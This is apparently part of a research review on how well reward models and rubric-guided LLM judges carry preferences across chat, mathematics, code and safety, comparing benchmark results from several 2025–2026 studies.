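It is hard to get a baseline for this kind of reward model, because its scoring layer produces no meaningful scores before training. Researchers could instead prompt Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to choose between the answers, but the change of format would affect the comparison. With the same preferences and the same starting model, the ordinary reward model scored 82.7% in mathematics and the generative one scored 70.8%.

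Results from the generative models suggest that the choice of preferences matters far less than the choice of starting model. Wang and colleagues trained the Nemotron model on four preference collections, including the older HelpSteer2, whose makers had excluded code prompts. Mathematics scores ranged only from 91.2% to 92.7%, and code scores from 73.9% to 75.0%.

### Other tests across domains

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ran a more controlled test with six starting models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds for each. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback correctly judged 75.2% of unseen UltraFeedback pairs and 62.1% of pairs in mathematics and code. Those trained on mathematics correctly judged 97.1% of unseen mathematics pairs but 50.5% of pairs from chat and code, no better than guessing.

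Chat preferences therefore seem to have carried over better than mathematical ones. But UltraFeedback already includes some reasoning and technical prompts, which makes the test easier for chat preferences.

Razin and colleagues also derive how one training pair changes the score of an unrelated answer. Let h be the list of numbers by which the model represents a prompt and answer internally. If training adjusts only the scoring layer, then for a small training step

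change in score of a new answer ∝ h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose h had two entries, one for correctness and one for length. If a preferred chat answer was (1, 3) and the rejected one was (0, 1), the difference would be (1, 2). A short correct proof at (1, 1) would then gain 1 + 2 = 3 units, while a long wrong proof at (0, 3) would gain 0 + 6 = 6. Training on this chat pair would increase the reward for correctness in mathematics, but it would increase the reward for length more. Real representations have thousands of entries, and few have such a clear meaning.

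How a model stores preferences also affects transfer. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much training has raised the model's probability of writing it. When Razin and colleagues trained such models on UltraFeedback, the models did worse than ordinary reward models on unseen chat pairs (64.6%) but better on mathematics and code (72.0%). Part of the mathematics and code test came from the first RewardBench, whose mathematics answers contain formatting clues, so the 72.0% figure may overstate the models' ability to find errors.

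Other researchers have found that specialist data can help with chat. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that including preferences about mathematics improved a 27-billion-parameter reward model in other domains, especially on difficult chat questions. In *CodeScaler* (2026), a reward model trained only on code scored higher on RM-Bench than a general-purpose Skywork model, by 2.4 points in chat, 4.9 in mathematics and 3.3 in code.

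The *CodeScaler* result contrasts with the poor scores of the HelpSteer3 code model. *CodeScaler* is about training models to write programs and selecting the best ones, so its data presumably favors working code over comments and style. If so, code preferences can be useful in other domains when the labels reflect correctness.

*RM-OPD* (2026) includes the untrained baseline that the HelpSteer3 experiment lacks. Its starting model scored 59.43% on RM-Bench chat comparisons in which both answers had the same style. Training on a mixture of three specialist domains lowered the score to 58.14%. Training a separate specialist for each domain and then using all three to teach one model raised it to 60.98%. These scores are 230, 225 and 236 correct verdicts out of 387, and differences this small are not good evidence of transfer.

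*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) measures how well trained models solve problems, not how well they judge answers. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematical performance nearly as much as training on mathematics problems with automatic checking, whereas gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model. A chat-based signal can evidently help a model use mathematical ability it already has, but this does not show that the reward model can tell a correct proof from a wrong one.

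### What carries over to written criteria

The HelpSteer3 reward models make it more plausible that a chat-derived rubric can help with mathematics, since training on the dataset's general preferences worked about as well there as training on specialist ones. They give less reason to expect an improvement in code, where the general model scored lowest of the four. The rubric also helped Qwen3-32B less with code than with mathematics, perhaps because errors in code are harder to spot.

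The two methods differ most in how they handle style. The general reward model learned to favour elaborate answers, whereas the rubric from the same part of the dataset seems to have weakened that preference in Qwen3-32B. Training a reward model can pick up any regularity in thousands of comparisons, including one that no annotator would defend, but a rubric contains only what the extracting model wrote down.

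A direct comparison would use the same model and the same preferences for both a reward model and a judge with a rubric. Researchers could extract one rubric from each part of HelpSteer3, give each to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a judge, and include a run without a rubric. If the rubric from the code part told the judge to reward comments in code, they could delete that line and test again, whereas removing the same preference from a reward model would require changing its training data and retraining it.

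## Whether criteria written for the domain or the question do better

The HelpSteer3 rubric made Qwen3-32B 2 to 3 points more accurate in mathematics and code, but criteria written for mathematics, or for one particular problem, might have helped more. They would also take more work, since even with domain rubrics, someone would have to write one for each domain and find a way to sort incoming questions.

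No published study seems to have given one judge all three kinds of rubric and reported its accuracy in each domain. The available studies make narrower comparisons and differ in their judges, voting and averaging, so only the differences within a study are informative.

### A short list for each domain

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, trained a judge that uses one or two fixed criteria they wrote for each domain and adds one to three of its own for each question.

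| Domain | Fixed criteria | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Usefulness | An accurate, clear answer with helpful detail |
| Mathematics | Correctness, logic | The right result, reached by suitable methods and coherent steps |
| Code | Correctness, logic | A program that runs, gives the expected output and uses a suitable algorithm |
| Safety | Safety | Refusing harmful or illegal requests politely and answering legitimate ones |

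Unlike the HelpSteer3 rubric, the safety criterion includes a rule about when to refuse. It covers violence, self-harm, fraud and malware, but also excessive drinking, so it is partly a content policy. Its scoring scale is awkward because the judge grades a single answer, while a middling score describes a model's record over many prompts. That score is for a model that recognises most harmful prompts but occasionally misses a less obvious one.

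The scale for code has a different weakness, which is that it can give 6 to 8 points out of 10 to a program that produces the expected output but misses edge cases. RM-Bench's faulty rounding program, which goes wrong only on some numbers ending in .5, might fit that description.

In one example, a user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead. To compare two answers, the judge added criteria about clarity, common household items and safety precautions. It weighted usefulness at 0.6 and each added criterion at 0.1, and scored soaking in vinegar (8.8) above scrubbing with a brush (5.4). When it scored the answers separately, it wrote different criteria for each. The brush answer lost points for not being comprehensive, a criterion the judge had not applied to the vinegar answer. A fixed list avoids this problem because it applies the same criteria to every answer.

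Jian and colleagues also trained versions of the judge with only the fixed criteria or only the generated ones, and tested them on the first RewardBench, whose reasoning category covers mathematics and code.

| Criteria | Chat (%) | Hard chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed domain criteria only | 92.5 | 64.7 | 77.0 | 87.2 |
| Generated criteria only | 88.6 | 70.4 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
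| Both | 90.8 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 87.0 |

The fixed criteria did better in reasoning by 3.4 points, and the generated ones did better in safety by 5. In mathematics, "the final answer is correct" covers nearly everything that matters, so further criteria may only distract the judge. What makes a request harmful varies more, so a criterion written for the particular request could help.

The training data may also explain the safety result. Jian and colleagues sorted much of it into mathematics, code and chat, with no separate safety category, so the judge probably did not use the safety criterion during training. They also report the best score each version reached during training, and a repeated run might give different gaps between versions.

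A further comparison suggests that the criteria did little for safety. Jian and colleagues trained ordinary reward models, which use no criteria, on the same preference pairs. With 8 billion parameters, the ordinary model scored 87.4% on safety and *PaTaRM* 87.2%. With 14 billion, the scores were 87.6% and 87.8%. In reasoning, *PaTaRM* led by 5.8 points at the smaller size and 2.3 at the larger, possibly because it writes an analysis before scoring.

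Showing *PaTaRM* both answers at once also changed its results. On RM-Bench, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 74.5% in chat and from 70.2% to 75.7% in code, but fell from 88.1% to 85.4% in safety. These changes are as large as many of the gains researchers attribute to better criteria.

### Solving the problem before judging it

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the judge sort each question into chat or reasoning. For chat, which includes safety questions, the judge writes weighted criteria, explains its choice and then compares the answers. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution, without writing criteria.

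To measure the effect of each instruction, they trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning and tested them on the first RewardBench.

| Version | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Trained to judge, with no guidance | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| Trained to write criteria for every question | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| Trained to sort questions and solve reasoning problems first | 91.6 | 96.3 |

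Writing criteria did not improve the reasoning score. Sorting the questions and solving the reasoning problems first removed about a third of the remaining errors. The safety score rose by 1.1 points with criteria and by another 0.8 points with sorting, but chance could explain either gain.

The finished *RM-R1* judges show how much problem-solving ability matters. One 32-billion-parameter version started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, and another from a Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The prompt that Chen and colleagues print for the reasoning version does not include instructions to sort questions or write criteria. On RM-Bench, the reasoning version still scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, compared with 80.2% and 66.8% for the other version. Their scores in chat and safety were within 1.5 points of each other.

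A judge that relies on its own solution can also be misled, because if that solution is wrong, it checks the responses against a wrong answer. GPT-4o was better at judging JudgeBench's mathematics pairs than at solving the problems, so it would probably have misjudged some pairs that it got right if it had trusted only its own solutions.

### Criteria for one question

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for medicine and science, using either one generic list of criteria or question-specific criteria as the reward. The model trained with the generic list did worse on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They explain that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes people commonly make on it.

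This is the most direct evidence for tailoring criteria, but it measures the trained model's answers, not the judge's accuracy. The weighting also differed, since every item on the generic list counted equally, while essential question-specific items counted more than optional ones. HealthBench's conversation-specific grading may also favour a model trained in a similar way, but this concern does not apply to GPQA-Diamond.

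Much of the benefit of question-specific criteria came from reference answers. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on HealthBench questions with different rewards:

| Reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| A judge's overall rating, with no criteria or reference answer | 23.9 |
| A judge's comparison with a reference answer, with no criteria | 31.7 |
| Generated criteria, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
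| Generated criteria, written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8 |

Using criteria written without a reference answer worked much better than using no criteria, but no better than giving the judge the reference answer directly. A developer who has no reference answers should therefore expect less from question-specific criteria than the best results suggest.

One published example shows how such criteria can go wrong. The question asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The generated rubric repeats the word and lists an explanation of immulcifiers as important, so an answer that pointed out the mistake could lose credit. The reference answer is only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so it could not have prevented this.

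The other example is about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic. One criterion describes the mistake of failing to mention the risk of correcting the acidity too fast. But the scoring method gives credit for meeting each criterion, including those that describe mistakes. A judge that took the wording literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

### Testing criteria before using them

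Two 2026 studies revise question-specific criteria before any judge uses them. *Rubrics on Trial* tests whether each proposed criterion is necessary. For example, a model might propose the criterion "check the options in at least two separate steps" for the question of which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime.

The program writes an answer that meets the criterion, then removes the two steps the criterion requires. This leaves the answer worse, with no justification, so the criterion looks useful. The program therefore also writes a good answer that ignores the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3". Splitting that reasoning into two steps does not improve it, so the program rejects the criterion.

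*RubricArmor* looks for missing criteria instead. An attacking model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric. For example, if the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only the city's name, an answer that says "Paris" but places it in Asia gets full marks. Another model then adds a criterion that catches the error. The program keeps the revised rubric if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model approves.

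In both studies, GPT-4.1-mini checks each answer against each criterion, and the answer that meets more of them wins. A tie counts as half correct. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for criteria written in one attempt and for revised criteria.

| Domain | *Rubrics on Trial* (%) | Share of errors removed | *RubricArmor* (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 63.0 → 68.0 | 13% | 64.4 → 68.5 | 12% |
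| Mathematics | 79.6 → 91.3 | 57% | 77.6 → 86.2 | 39% |
| Code | 65.4 → 69.7 | 12% | 69.0 → 71.7 | 9% |
| Safety | 86.1 → 89.6 | 26% | 89.9 → 91.6 | 17% |

Mathematics, where a criterion can contain the correct answer, benefits most. Safety gained the fewest points in both studies, although it ranks second by share of errors removed. Chance could explain some or all of the safety gains of 3.6 and 1.7 points, which were measured on 441 prompts, but it is very unlikely to explain the gains in mathematics.

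Neither table includes GPT-4.1-mini without criteria, so the criteria from a single attempt may have been better or worse than none. The gains also depend on the judge. When *Rubrics on Trial* replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and kept the same criteria, the gain across RM-Bench halved from 7.0 points to 3.5. Gemini was already more accurate with the unrevised criteria, so revision had less to correct.

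### Splitting and weighting criteria

Shen and colleagues treat a criterion as too broad if more than two of eight sample answers to a question meet it. A language model then splits it into narrower criteria. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

A longer list creates a new problem, because several criteria may reward the same quality. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on how often a weighted vote of criteria picks the wrong answer:

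P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the right answer, and Σ measures how much the criteria's errors vary and coincide. The limit is lower when the criteria are informative and their errors differ. The limit assumes that every criterion favours the right answer more often than not, so the method filters out criteria that favour a weaker model's answers.

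Suppose a judge uses five criteria, each right about 70% of the time, and three of them are almost copies of one another. With equal weights, the three copies always win the vote, so the judge is also right about 70% of the time. The method of Shen and colleagues would reduce each copy's weight to about 0.58 votes. The copies would then have 1.73 votes in total, so the other two criteria, with one vote each, could overrule them when those two agree. If those two err independently, accuracy rises to about 78%.

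The weights mattered less than the criteria. Equally weighted criteria raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 14.4 points, and adjusting the weights added another 3.3 points, or about 12 of the 350 pairs. Part of the 14.4-point gain may come from the sample answers, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote half of them. GPT-4o could have copied correct results from those answers into its criteria.

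Another approach is to weight criteria by importance. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, have a language model compare every pair of criteria in both orders. If the model contradicts itself, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, the program queries it again. The weights come from a matrix of these comparisons, in which the more important criterion in each pair counts as a fixed multiple of the other.

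If correctness counts three times as much as each style criterion, a rubric with one correctness criterion and two style criteria would have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A plain correct answer would beat a friendly, well-formatted wrong one by 0.6 to 0.4. But with four style criteria, the wrong answer would win by 4/7 to 3/7. Weighting therefore protects correctness only when there are few minor criteria. In mathematics and code, it is safer to let correctness decide and use style only to break ties.

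*Not All Criteria Matter* reports consistent gains over equal weights, but the only RM-Bench domain it covers is chat. The evidence on weighting is also mixed. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels marking criteria as essential, important or optional, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%.

### When tailored criteria mislead a judge

Carelessly written criteria can be worse than none, even for ordinary chat. Besides JudgeBench, Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. There it agreed with people 67.1% of the time without criteria, 55.2% with criteria it wrote from the question alone, and 64.7% with criteria it wrote after also seeing sample answers. Llama 3.1 405B showed the same pattern, with 66.9%, 56.7% and 65.9%. The method that splits and weights criteria raised agreement to 73.7% for GPT-4o and 70.9% for Llama, both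 higher than without criteria.

Ties may again account for part of the fall, but criteria can also lead a judge to assess the wrong things. Chen and colleagues describe a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One judge wrote criteria for relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and chose a tidy list that included symptoms not typical of the disease. *RM-R1* gave accuracy the highest weight and chose the other answer. The general HelpSteer3 rubric always includes factual accuracy, so it would have avoided this omission.

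Language models can't reliably find bad criteria by reading them. In an experiment from *Rubrics on Trial*, a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to sound rubrics from three datasets, and two other models tried to identify the original rubric. When they compared only the text, they picked the original less than half the time in five of six tests, and only 15% of the time in one. When they compared answers written to satisfy each rubric, they were right 65% to 91% of the time. People might do better, but developers should still test criteria on real answers before trusting them.

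### Safety does not clearly benefit most

Tailoring criteria helps safety judgements less reliably than mathematical ones. Generated criteria beat the fixed ones on safety in *PaTaRM*, but revising the criteria added few points on RM-Bench, and some methods made safety judgements much worse. *Rubrics on Trial* and *RubricArmor* both tested the splitting method of Shen and colleagues with equal weights, as well as a model from OpenRubrics, a project that trains models to write rubrics. The table shows the change relative to criteria written in one attempt.

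| Method and study | Chat (points) | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, *Rubrics on Trial* | −4.2 | +1.4 | +1.5 | −9.7 |
| Splitting, *RubricArmor* | −4.4 | +6.1 | −3.0 | −9.0 |
| OpenRubrics model, *Rubrics on Trial* | +2.4 | −12.6 | +3.8 | −9.4 |
| OpenRubrics model, *RubricArmor* | +1.9 | −10.4 | −0.1 | −15.1 |

Splitting criteria improved mathematics scores in both studies but lowered safety scores by at least 9 points. The splitting rule may explain the drop in safety. If all eight sample answers to a bomb-making request are refusals, they all meet the criterion "declines to help", so the program would treat that criterion as too broad and split it into details such as tone, explanation and alternatives. A harmful answer with a polite warning could then meet more of the criteria than a brief refusal.

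The filter that removes misleading criteria could also fail on risky requests. It relies on the stronger model giving the better answer, but that model may not follow the benchmark's refusal policy.

The OpenRubrics model gained a little in chat but lost a lot in mathematics and safety. *RubricArmor* concludes that such models do not transfer well beyond the domains they were trained on. The model's size may also contribute, because it has only 8 billion parameters and its criteria were compared with those from much larger models. A small model may be unable to solve the mathematics problems for which it writes criteria.

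None of these studies reports results for should-refuse and should-respond prompts separately, so a gain in safety could come from a judge that just favours refusals more. The comparison with code is closer. In both studies, revision added slightly more points in code than in safety, but it removed a larger share of the errors in safety, which had fewer to begin with.

Safety criteria tailored to each request also depend on which model writes them. When Chen and colleagues collected example judgements for training *RM-R1*, they noticed that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took safety into account, while OpenAI's o3 tended to prioritise helpfulness. Two models writing criteria for the same risky request could therefore produce different policies. A fixed domain criterion, like the one in *PaTaRM*, at least lets a developer choose one policy and apply it to every request.
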